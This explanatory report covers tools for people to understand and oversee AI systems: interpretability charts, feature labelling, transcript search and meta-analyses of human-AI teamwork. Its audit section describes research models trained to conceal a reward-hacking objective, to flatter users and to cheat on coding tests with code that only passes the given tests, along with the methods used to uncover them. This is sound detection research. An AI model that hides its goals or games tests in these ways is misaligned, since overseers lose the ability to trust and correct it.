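Software that explains a fraud model typically draws three kinds of chart. A global chart ranks the input features by their influence across many claims. A dependence plot shows how one feature's influence changes with its value, for example as the amount billed rises. A local chart divides the score for a single claim into contributions from each feature. SHAP calculates these contributions for a complex model after training. A generalised additive model (GAM) is simpler, because it adds up a separate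 curve for each feature and the software can plot those curves directly.

The contributions are usually in log-odds, which few people find intuitive. A contribution of +1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so it raises a 50% probability to 73% but a 5% probability to only about 13%. Someone who reads the axis as a probability will misjudge how much a feature matters.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied how well data scientists use these charts. They first interviewed six data scientists about problems in their daily work, then built those problems into a census dataset on incomes. For example, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as someone filling in missing values might. The model then predicted unusually high incomes for 38-year-olds. Eleven data scientists explored the data and the model with either GAM or SHAP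 charts, while researchers watched and asked questions related to each problem.

On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems. Four of the 11 questioned the jump at age 38, and only one noticed that the data listed the same kind of employer under three names. Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it."

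A survey of 197 people with machine learning experience then tested whether the content of the charts mattered. Half saw the real charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least influential features appeared to be the most influential. People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they took in some of the content. But they were no more likely to mention a suspicion about the data, the model or the software, and they rated the model about as ready for use as the others did. Across all groups, about two thirds rated it above neutral.

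Only 5.6% of participants could accurately explain the score axis on the local chart, and only 1.9% could do so for each of the other two charts. GAM users read the charts more accurately than SHAP users. People with more machine learning experience also read them more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

Everyone in both studies had charts, so the results can't show whether people would have found more or fewer problems without them. The survey took about 44 minutes, and people who use the software for months may learn to read its charts. But the survey participants had a tutorial they could consult, so more documentation may not be enough.

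### From activation to label

Researchers look for features in a language model's activations, the internal numbers that activation steering changes, because the model has no input columns with names like "amount billed". Here, a feature is a direction in those numbers that seems to correspond to a concept. Feature browsers such as the website Neuronpedia show each feature with a label and some examples. Producing that label from the activations takes several steps.

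**Finding a direction.** A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model that learns to rebuild a list of activations, h, by adding up directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here dᵢ is a direction and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. Training penalises both the error in rebuilding h and the total activation, so most features are zero for any given word. Suppose h is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use the first two directions at strengths 3 and 4, for a total activation of 7, or the third alone at strength 5. Both rebuild h exactly, but the single feature has the lower penalty.

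The rebuilt list rarely matches h exactly, and the browser never shows the difference. Some features also mix unrelated concepts. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, mention one that responds to both clothing and the name Ernest.

**Collecting examples.** Software runs a large collection of text through the model and saves the passages that activate a feature most strongly. If the collection contains few medical bills, a feature for duplicate billing may look like a feature for repeated numbers. The strongest examples can also mislead people about what activates the feature weakly.

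Features are usually labelled by another language model, which works from a handful of examples, because labelling them by hand takes too long. The dictionary that Boggust and colleagues used has 24,576 features for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an old and very small language model. At two minutes each, a person would need about 20 working weeks to label them. Boggust and colleagues compared two common automated methods with their own, which writes labels in a compact notation. When they repeated the labelling with different samples of a feature's examples, their method produced an identical label 34% of the time, while the common methods did so 12% and 0% of the time. Labels with different wording can mean the same thing, but a person searching the browser for a phrase would find one and miss another.

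The labelling model can also add meaning that a feature doesn't have. A feature responded only to the digits "54", but one label described them as indicating "a year, time, or numeric reference frequently associated with events".

A language model then tests the label, for example by using it to guess which passages activate the feature. The passages that don't activate it are chosen at random, which makes the test easier. If a feature responds to a time followed by "p.m.", the label "times in the evening" would score almost as well as the correct one because random passages seldom mention a time, even though the label wrongly includes "eight o'clock at night".

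To test what people understand from descriptions of a model's features, Boggust and colleagues gave 24 AI experts descriptions of 12 features. For each description, participants wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and a similar fourth phrase that should not. The score was the highest activation from the first three phrases minus the activation from the fourth, so participants did well only if they knew where the feature stopped responding.

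The researchers had chosen features with accurate labels in both ordinary language and their notation, but people did as well or better with the notation on nine of the 12 features. One feature responded to variants of "expected to", but its ordinary-language label added that the phrase often indicates anticipation. A participant therefore offered a sentence about what "expected to" means as a near miss, and it strongly activated the feature. For the "p.m." feature, another participant wrote about an evening time without using "p.m.".

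Shorter labels were not always better. One feature responded to days of the week, but only weakly to a day on its own. The shorter label, written in notation, was "days of the week", so many people wrote just "Monday". The longer label mentioned specific events, which led people to write fuller phrases that activated the feature more strongly. Two labels can therefore both seem accurate but give people different ideas of what a feature does. All 24 participants worked at the same institution as some of the researchers, and the study tested whether they could predict a feature's activation, not what the model would write.

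Automated scoring also relies on a model applying a description much as a person would. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) compared human and model ratings based on descriptions of what a model's training had rewarded. Fifteen crowdworkers made 400 judgments, rating responses with these descriptions and a scoring guide. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.497 with a language model's, so each set of ratings accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

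A browser can help users check a feature's label by letting them test the feature on their own text. *ConceptViz* (2025) describes a browser of this kind and gives the example of a user looking for a superhero feature. The user found a promising one, but testing showed that it responded to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter and not to traditional heroes such as Hercules.

### Graphs of a computation

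A model's answer depends on many features, and a computation graph shows how they influence each other. Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph might have an arrow from a "Dallas" feature to a "Texas" feature, and another from "Texas" to the answer. If the "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and each unit adds 0.5 to the score for "Austin", the second arrow has a strength of 2. A researcher can switch off the "Texas" feature and see whether "Austin" becomes less likely.

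A complete graph would have too many arrows to read, so software removes the weak ones and researchers group features that seem to do the same job. Inconsistent labels make the grouping harder. In one model that Boggust and colleagues studied, two features in different layers responded to the word "Advertisement", but one was labelled "the word Advertisement" and the other "advertisement markers", so a reader could easily think they did different jobs. Boggust and colleagues also note that recent work on these graphs needed skilled people to rewrite the labels. The finished graph is therefore partly its author's interpretation.

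Labeling errors accumulate along a path, much as an agent's errors accumulate over the steps of a task. Switching off a feature tests whether it affects the answer, but not whether its label is right. If the feature labeled "Texas" really stood for the southern United States, switching it off would still make "Austin" less likely. The researcher would have to try other prompts, such as one about a city in Georgia, to find out which the feature stands for. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes an interface for making such analyses easier to follow, and acknowledges that users might need richer tools for intervening in a model.

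### Finding a hidden objective

An audit is a more practical test of these tools, because the auditor has to discover something the interface doesn't name. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model in reward hacking (earning high scores in training without doing what the scores are supposed to measure). They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams with different access to the model then tried to find out what was wrong with it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The techniques in that work included prompting the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things it has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant.

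The exercise shows that people can find a concealed objective at least some of the time. It can't give a reliable success rate, since three successes out of four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. It is also weak evidence about which tools work, because teams differ in skill and can combine several tools. Even if access made no difference, a single failing team would be the one with the least access a quarter of the time. A team also can't repeat the audit with a different tool once it knows the answer.

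Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent that can start each audit afresh. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. The agent questioned a model through an ordinary chat, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool.

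| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many replies with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used a second language model to generate varied prompts and did not look inside the audited model. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. With one version of the model, which opposed AI regulation, they raised the number of successful audits from one in 16 to eight, but two of the prompting tools led to 15 successful audits out of 16 on the same version.

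Some tools produced clues that the agent failed to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead. Summaries of earlier conversations helped the agent recognise a model that deferred to users. It succeeded in 41 of 64 audits with the summaries and 17 without them. But for a model that withheld information to protect animals, successes fell from 60 to 37. Agents that read the summaries frequently pursued ideas from them and questioned the model only about a third as often.

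The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so these percentages don't predict how well human auditors would do. The hidden behaviours also came from narrow additional training, which may make them easier to find than problems that arise in ordinary training. The main lesson for developers of auditing tools is that testing whether a tool's output contains a clue is not enough, because the auditor also has to notice the clue and know what to try next.

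Comparing what models write can work as well as looking inside them. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for finding how one model's behaviour differs from another's. A language model that described the differences in plain language performed about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, although its descriptions were usually more abstract. This comparison was also automated, but it suggests that developers should try a simple method before asking people to learn a complicated browser.

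### Searching agent transcripts

An agent's transcript is already in words, but it may be too long to read in full. One transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts* by the research organisation Transluce. Transluce built Docent to search large collections of transcripts. A user might ask whether the claims agent ever tries to open records that don't exist. One language model call checks each transcript against that question, and a later step groups the results by cause, as Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes. Transluce's *Docent Agent* adds that the final report cites the runs behind each of its claims, so the user can check those runs.

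In one demonstration, Transluce used Docent to find that GPT-4o was failing some tasks in InterCode, a test sometimes used to assess cyber risk, because software packages were missing from the test environment. Adding the packages raised the model's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. This is good evidence that reading transcripts can reveal fixable faults that a score doesn't show. But Transluce chose the example and didn't compare Docent with a person reading a few failed runs, who might have noticed the same error messages.

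A search can also give a false impression of how common a behaviour is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain it, and the language model finds 90 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The user gets 288 results, and only 31% are correct. Reading the flagged transcripts would reveal most of the false alarms, but not the ten transcripts that the search missed. Reading 100 unflagged transcripts at random would have only about a 10% chance of finding any of those ten.

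Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe a tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for following a single long agent run. It puts recorded events, token use and the work of subordinate agents on one timeline, with labels that a language model assigns to each phase. They tried it on a run in which agents generated 13 million tokens while writing a research paper. The timeline showed plenty of routine operations and manuscript writing, but little sign that the agents spent a sustained period forming hypotheses.

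That finding depends on how the analysts defined "forming hypotheses" and which model applied it. The researchers warn that many such reasonable choices can add up to a result nobody can reproduce. Transect therefore records the definitions and each model's judgments. Users can also have several models label the same run, but their agreement doesn't prove the labels are right, since the models may share a mistake. A label for a subordinate agent also describes the instructions it received, which may differ from what it did. UK AISI recommends reading at least a few transcripts by hand before analysing a collection, which would help an analyst notice a badly chosen category.

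Better displays help people find information faster. In a study of *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, such as which files it had produced. They took an average of 90 seconds per question with the new interface and 145 with an existing dashboard. But looking up a file is easier than noticing that an agent has made a bad assumption.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested that harder task in three studies of 12 people each (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). In the first, participants used an agent whose interface listed every step, with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart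 of the process and the most with a list of the task's requirements.

The researchers then built a new interface that stated the requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study, people found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were also about 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

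With only 12 participants, the third study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Still, a designer who had measured only speed would have concluded that the new interface was better. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 12 experienced users of coding agents doubted the summaries that agents write about their own work and wanted to see the recorded actions instead. They also wanted to go back to the step where a run went wrong and continue from there instead of starting over.

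## Whether people and AI do better together

An insurer that buys a fraud tool wants its claims reviewer to do better with the tool than without it. The insurer may also want the reviewer to do better with the tool than the tool does alone, since otherwise it could let the tool decide. Experiments usually find that people do better with AI than alone. On average, though, a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two does alone.

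### Augmentation and synergy

Augmentation is a person with AI doing better than the person alone. Synergy is a person with AI doing better than whichever of the two is better alone. As differences in score:

- Augmentation = pair − person alone
- Synergy = pair − the better of person alone and AI alone

A claims reviewer gave 70 right answers in 100 alone and 82 with a tool that was right on 80 by itself. Augmentation, the gain over the person alone, was 12 points. Synergy, the gain over the better of the person and the tool alone, was 2 points. If the reviewer had given 78 right answers with the tool, augmentation would have been 8 points and synergy −2.

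Experiments measure performance in different units, such as accuracy, minutes or ratings of quality. To combine them, researchers convert each difference to Hedges' g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the two groups, and s is their pooled standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around each group's average. J is a small correction for the number of participants, N, and equals about 1 − 3/(4N − 9). Suppose 20 reviewers with a tool average 82 right answers, 20 without it average 78, and the standard deviation is 8. The difference of four answers is half a standard deviation and J is 0.98, so g is 0.49. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the standard deviation were 4, the same difference would give a g of 0.98, so g alone doesn't show how much a gain is worth to the insurer.

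### Two meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes one that AI agents carry out and update as new papers appear. Its October 2026 run covers peer-reviewed experiments with generative AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reports a similar analysis that the same researchers did by hand, mostly of older kinds of AI. The two analyses have almost no studies in common.

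| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Pair compared with person alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |

If scores follow a normal curve, a g of 0.53 means that the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. The negative figures mean that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The 2026 figure is lower than the 2024 one, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap (−0.52 to −0.18 and −0.39 to −0.07), so this is weak evidence that synergy has declined. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) notes that the earlier analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

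There is much less evidence on synergy than on augmentation. In the 2026 analysis, only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, while 451 compared people with and without it. Removing eight outlying experiments changed the synergy estimate from −0.35 to −0.20, which is still a loss. The augmentation estimate may be somewhat too high because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

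The test for synergy is also slightly biased against the human-AI pair. If a person and an AI are equally good, one will still score higher by chance in each experiment, and researchers compare the pair with that higher score. If each average has a standard error of 2 points, the higher of the two will be about 1.1 points above the true level. This bias could hide a small gain but is unlikely to explain an average loss of a third of a standard deviation.

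AI agents did nearly all the work for the 2026 analysis. Models from OpenAI's GPT-6 family screened the abstracts, read the papers and extracted the figures. Claude Fable 5.1, from a different company, then rechecked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of those about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers, and it found no errors in the extracted averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. With a sample of 30, up to about one in ten papers overall could still contain such errors. The researchers also checked 30 papers per stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check.

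*A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* cites cases in which AI tools left out outcomes or made up numbers when extracting data, and warns that such errors can reach the final estimate unnoticed. A tool might also misjudge whether a high score is good or bad, which would turn a gain into a loss. Random reversals would pull the average towards zero, so they would be unlikely to produce a clearly negative result. The analysis done by hand also gave a similar result, which is further reassurance.

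Neither average shows that an insurer should remove its reviewer. The law may require a person to decide, and the experiments measured only what researchers chose to score, which may leave out fairness to patients or what the reviewer learns. The results also varied widely. In the 2026 analysis, about 94% of the variation in synergy effect sizes reflected real differences between studies rather than sampling error, so a particular team's circumstances matter more than the average.

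### Which teams do better

In the 2024 analysis, the best predictor of synergy was who was better at the task alone. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair fell short of it (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design and an AI with the same accuracy on different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
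| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The results depended heavily on this judgement because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied.

The 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI assistance (augmentation) when the AI was better at the task than they were. This fits the earlier result, because a strong AI can greatly raise a weak reviewer's score even if the reviewer still overrides some of its right answers.

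The kind of task may matter too. In the 2024 data, pairs showed a loss when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) and seemed to show a gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Creative work often includes routine parts that AI can fill in once a person has supplied the idea. But in the 2026 data, AI was further ahead of people on decisions than on creative tasks, so the apparent effect of the task may partly reflect the gap in ability between AI and people.

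Dividing the work is a more practical option for a designer. For example, the fraud tool could search for duplicate invoices while the reviewer phones clinics about unusual treatments, so they don't both judge the same question. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task in advance. By 2026 there were more, and division of labour was associated with greater augmentation (p = 0.005) and greater synergy (p = 0.031).

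These associations are exploratory. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each characteristic separately and did not correct for the number of tests. If researchers run 20 tests where there is no real effect, on average one will give a p-value below 0.05. Characteristics also tend to occur together. For example, researchers who divide a task probably choose one that divides easily, and such a task might have gone well under any arrangement.

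### Why explanations look better in the averages

People in the 2026 analysis also gained more from AI when it explained its answers (p = 0.002), whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. The newer result can be true even though explanations made people accept more wrong answers in the experiments described earlier. For example, if a tool is right on 80 of 100 claims and a reviewer alone is right on 60, a reviewer who accepts all the tool's answers will accept 20 wrong ones but still be right more often than when working alone.

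| | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Pair's right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 68 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 68 + 8 = 76 |
| With explanation | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

The explanation raises augmentation from 16 points to 20, even though the reviewer accepts four more wrong labels. But the pair only matches the tool's score of 80, which a reviewer could also reach by accepting every label. This would explain why the 2026 analysis links explanations to augmentation but reports no such link with synergy. Explanations could also occur alongside something else that helps, such as a more capable model or a task with more to explain.

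Explanations may help more when people find out whether the answer was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked whether participants in the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis received this feedback after each case. With explanations but no feedback, synergy was clearly negative (g = −0.31, from 148 effect sizes). With both, it tended to be positive (g = 0.30, from 24). People who learn the right answer each time can work out which explanations go with mistakes.

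The positive figure has a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true value could be zero. Only ten of the 74 papers included any feedback, and none varied it at random, so the better results may have come from other features of those studies. The typical study had 30 cases in one session, with no practice or feedback, which gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Claims reviewers may have the same problem for years, because an insurer can take months to discover a wrong decision. The insurer could mix in old claims with known outcomes and show the reviewer the answer immediately.

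### When a pair can win

A pair can beat both of its members only if they make different mistakes and someone can tell who is right when they disagree. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, express this mathematically. For decisions with two possible answers, the share of cases that both get wrong is:

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ × √[e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)]

Here e₁ and e₂ are the error rates of the person and the AI, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. ρ is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated. If the two are equally accurate, ρ is 1 when they always make mistakes on the same cases. They disagree on a share of cases equal to e₁ + e₂ − 2P(both wrong), and one of them is right in each of those cases. The table applies these formulas to a person and an AI that are each right 75% of the time.

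| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Disagree | Pair's accuracy if it resolves 50% of disagreements correctly | If 70% | If 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | 37.5% | 75% | 82.5% | 93.8% |
| 0.4 | 13.8% | 22.5% | 75% | 79.5% | 86.3% |
| 0.8 | 21.3% | 7.5% | 75% | 76.5% | 78.8% |

A person and an AI gain nothing from working together if they settle their disagreements by tossing a coin, however different their errors are. Even if they always settled them correctly, they would gain less than four points when the correlation between their errors is 0.8, because they would rarely disagree.

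When a person and an AI disagree, confidence can help settle the matter if both tend to be more confident when they are right. According to Guo and colleagues, this works less well as their errors become more correlated, because the remaining disagreements are increasingly cases where both are unsure. They derive a threshold correlation above which no rule based on answers and confidence can beat the better of the two. Their simple formula for this threshold holds only when both are barely better than guessing. If both are 75% accurate, it gives 2.25, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. The paper still uses radiologists with that accuracy as an example, so designers can take the general relationship from it, but not a specific cut-off.

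When one member of the pair is much stronger, the pair has to be better at settling disagreements to outperform that member. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a person is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they disagree on 34 cases in 100, and the AI is right in 27 of those. The person therefore has to pick the right answer in more than 79% of disagreements for the pair to beat the AI. The same calculation roughly explains the result for the fake hotel reviews. If the errors were unrelated, the AI was right in about 69% of disagreements, but people chose the right answer in only about 60%.

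People can do better with a less accurate AI if its mistakes are easier to predict. Suppose a reviewer can either accept an AI tool's label for a claim or work through the claim alone, with 90% accuracy. Tool A is right on 90% of claims, and its mistakes follow no pattern. Tool B is right on only 85%, but in every 100 claims it gets all 70 routine ones and half of the 30 unusual ones right. With A, the reviewer gets about 90 in 100 right whether they accept every label or none. With B, the reviewer can accept the labels on routine claims and work through the rest, for an expected score of 70 + 27 = 97.

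*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) studies teams in which a person can accept a model's recommendation or do the task alone. The researchers trained models to maximise the expected value of the team's decisions instead of the model's accuracy, taking account of the person's skill and how serious mistakes are. On several real datasets, the most accurate model did not always give the team the highest expected value. The researchers calculated these values without testing real people, who might find it harder to recognise when the model is reliable.

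The calculations assume that a pair can only choose between two existing answers. In a conversation, a person and an AI might arrive at an answer that neither would have given alone, so the limits derived by Guo and colleagues don't apply.

### From a model's score to a person's result

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer 396 multiple-choice questions while chatting with GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The questions covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning and came from a standard test of language models. A model's accuracy on its own did not predict how accurate people were when they used it.

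Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed answers from 667 of these people. Working alone, people answered 55.5% of questions correctly, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. When the models worked with people, the gap between them shrank from 32 points to about six. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 points and Llama by 16. They call these gains synergy, but in this report's terms the gains are augmentation, because they are measured against people working alone. People with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone, which is synergy in the stricter sense.

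People with AI improved even on questions that the model could not solve alone. Riedl and Weidmann found a different result when they reanalysed data from the experiments by Bansal and colleagues described earlier, where the AI gave a fixed answer and explanation. In those experiments, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. The results may differ because people could not question the AI in Bansal's experiments, but the two sets of experiments also used different tasks.

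Skill at working with AI correlated only moderately (0.34) with skill at working alone. People whose prompts showed more awareness of what the model did and didn't know got better answers from it, though they did no better when working alone. Language models rated the prompts for this awareness, and a good prompt may simply look more aware, so it is unclear whether teaching people to think about what the model knows would help.

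### Medical advice

GPT-4o was much less useful to people in a trial of medical self-assessment. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of patients with common conditions. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly web search.

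| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model were significantly worse at naming a relevant condition than people using their normal sources, and about as good at choosing what to do.

People often left out information that the models needed. The models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of conversations, far less often than when the models received the full description. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out necessary details, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models' output was also sensitive to wording. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one received advice to seek emergency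 care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Information was also lost between the models' replies and people's final answers. In at least about half of the conversations where a model mentioned a relevant condition, the person's final answer did not include one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions, of which 34% were correct, and of the conditions people then listed, 39% were correct. People were therefore barely better than chance at choosing among the suggestions. A chat window that listed the possible conditions with the symptoms for and against each might have made the choice easier, but the trial didn't test one.

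In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right, so exam scores would not have revealed the users' difficulty. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's own account and a well-organised case. Doctors close this gap by asking questions. The paper cites a classic study in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and talking to the patient matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 patients.

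The trial is limited as evidence about real patients because participants imagined symptoms they did not have, and people who are frightened or in pain might give more or less detail. The scoring also gave an advantage to a model that listed more conditions, because an answer counted as correct if any listed condition was relevant, and people listed only 1.3 on average.

The contrast with the multiple-choice questions fits the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis. On those questions, GPT-4o scored about 15 points higher than people alone, and people chose from a fixed set of answers. In the medical scenarios, the models were far better than people at naming conditions, and people had to decide what to tell the models.

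### Programming

*RealHumanEval* is an early example of the same comparison for code. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, gave 243 programmers 35 minutes to complete short tasks without AI or with one of seven models, which offered either chat or automatic completions. Better models saved people more time, but not in proportion to their scores on HumanEval, a standard coding test:

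- The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b, and people completed tasks about 23% faster with it.
- GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but people were only about 8% faster with it, a difference that could have been due to chance.

People showed no statistically significant gain in speed when using GPT-4o instead of GPT-3.5, but each model had only 25 to 35 users, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Programmers' preferences were also a poor guide to how much time a model saved. They accepted 5% of completions from CodeLlama-34b and 9% from CodeLlama-7b, although only the larger model seemed to save them time. All of these models are now very old, and the tasks were much shorter than the ones people give to current agents.

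*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built around tasks that need both a person and an AI. It adds complications to programming problems, such as vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code, along with repetitive work that takes a person a long time. Forty-five students and recent graduates each attempted two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that mostly ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

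| | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.67% |
| People alone | 18.89% |
| People with AI | 31.11% |

People and AI showed synergy, doing better together than either did alone. People completed 28 of 90 tasks with AI and 17 of 90 without it. The AI contributed ideas as well as typing, since about half of the participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that it suggested.

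AI alone scored near zero because Luo and colleagues kept only problems that their main model solved at most 5% of the time and other leading models at most 10%. The results therefore show that people can add a great deal on tasks where AI fails, but they do not measure how common such tasks are at work. The models date from July 2025 or earlier, and Luo and colleagues expect later agents to solve some of the tasks without help.

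### Whether newer models narrow the gap

Few studies have compared how recent models perform alone with how people perform when using them. The medical trial's data are from autumn 2024, and Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would help real users or just widen the gap. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* covers a health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. On written cases, the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. Its advice on borderline cases also tended to change if the description said that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor. Researchers tested the tool alone, so the results don't show how patients would do with it, but they suggest that what a patient chooses to mention still affects the advice.

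The clearest recent comparison is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which gave novices long sessions with several leading models. These novices did much better than novices without AI and often better than experts, but the models alone frequently did better still. With these stronger models, augmentation was large, but synergy was still usually missing.

People improve on a model's answers more when the model is weaker. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), people answered questions about documents using assistants with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters, all small by current standards. At every size, people with an assistant did better than the assistant alone. Some split a question into parts and asked the assistant each part separately. About a quarter of the time, people preferred to use the assistant together with the source document.

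Recchia and colleagues give a reason why this contribution might shrink. They reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people talking to a language model outperformed both the model and people alone. On factual questions, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. This suggests that some of the gain came from people simply answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't.

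As models improve, the remaining mistakes also become harder to find. Suppose the fraud tool is right on 99% of 10,000 claims, the reviewer alone is right on 70%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 3,040 claims, and the tool will be wrong on 70 of those. A reviewer who overrode the tool on 100 of those 3,040 claims would improve on its results only if the 100 included more than 50 of the 70 mistakes.

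## The case for giving interface research equal weight

A more accurate fraud tool won't help the reviewer pick out its remaining mistakes among thousands of disagreements, but a better screen might. Some researchers conclude from problems like this that the study of interfaces deserves as much weight as scaling and benchmarking. Scaling means training larger models with more data and computation, and benchmarking means scoring models on standard tests. The argument has four premises:

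1. The benefit of an AI system depends on the person and the system together.
2. Interface failures do not disappear as models improve.
3. Benchmarks direct researchers' effort.
4. Research on how people use AI gets less effort than it is worth.

If all four are true, interface research should get more effort than it does now. Whether it should get an equal share depends on how much each kind of work would add.

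### Who argues for what

In an informal blog post, thesephist wrote that the question of interfaces between people and AI is "at least as important to study deeply as the AGI question". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people can. In the same post, thesephist compared a person without the right interface to a mathematician without modern notation.

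*HCI for AGI* (Morris, 2025) sets out a research programme for human-computer interaction that covers interaction techniques, physical devices, benchmarks and data collection. In the abstract of a talk at Princeton, Morris wrote that the field must not become a "second class citizen" to AI. Morris also asked there how people can judge an answer when the system reached it by methods unlike human reasoning, or too complex for one person to follow. Morris directs research on human-AI interaction at Google DeepMind, and so has a professional interest in the argument. That position also shows that at least one leading laboratory already has a director for this work.

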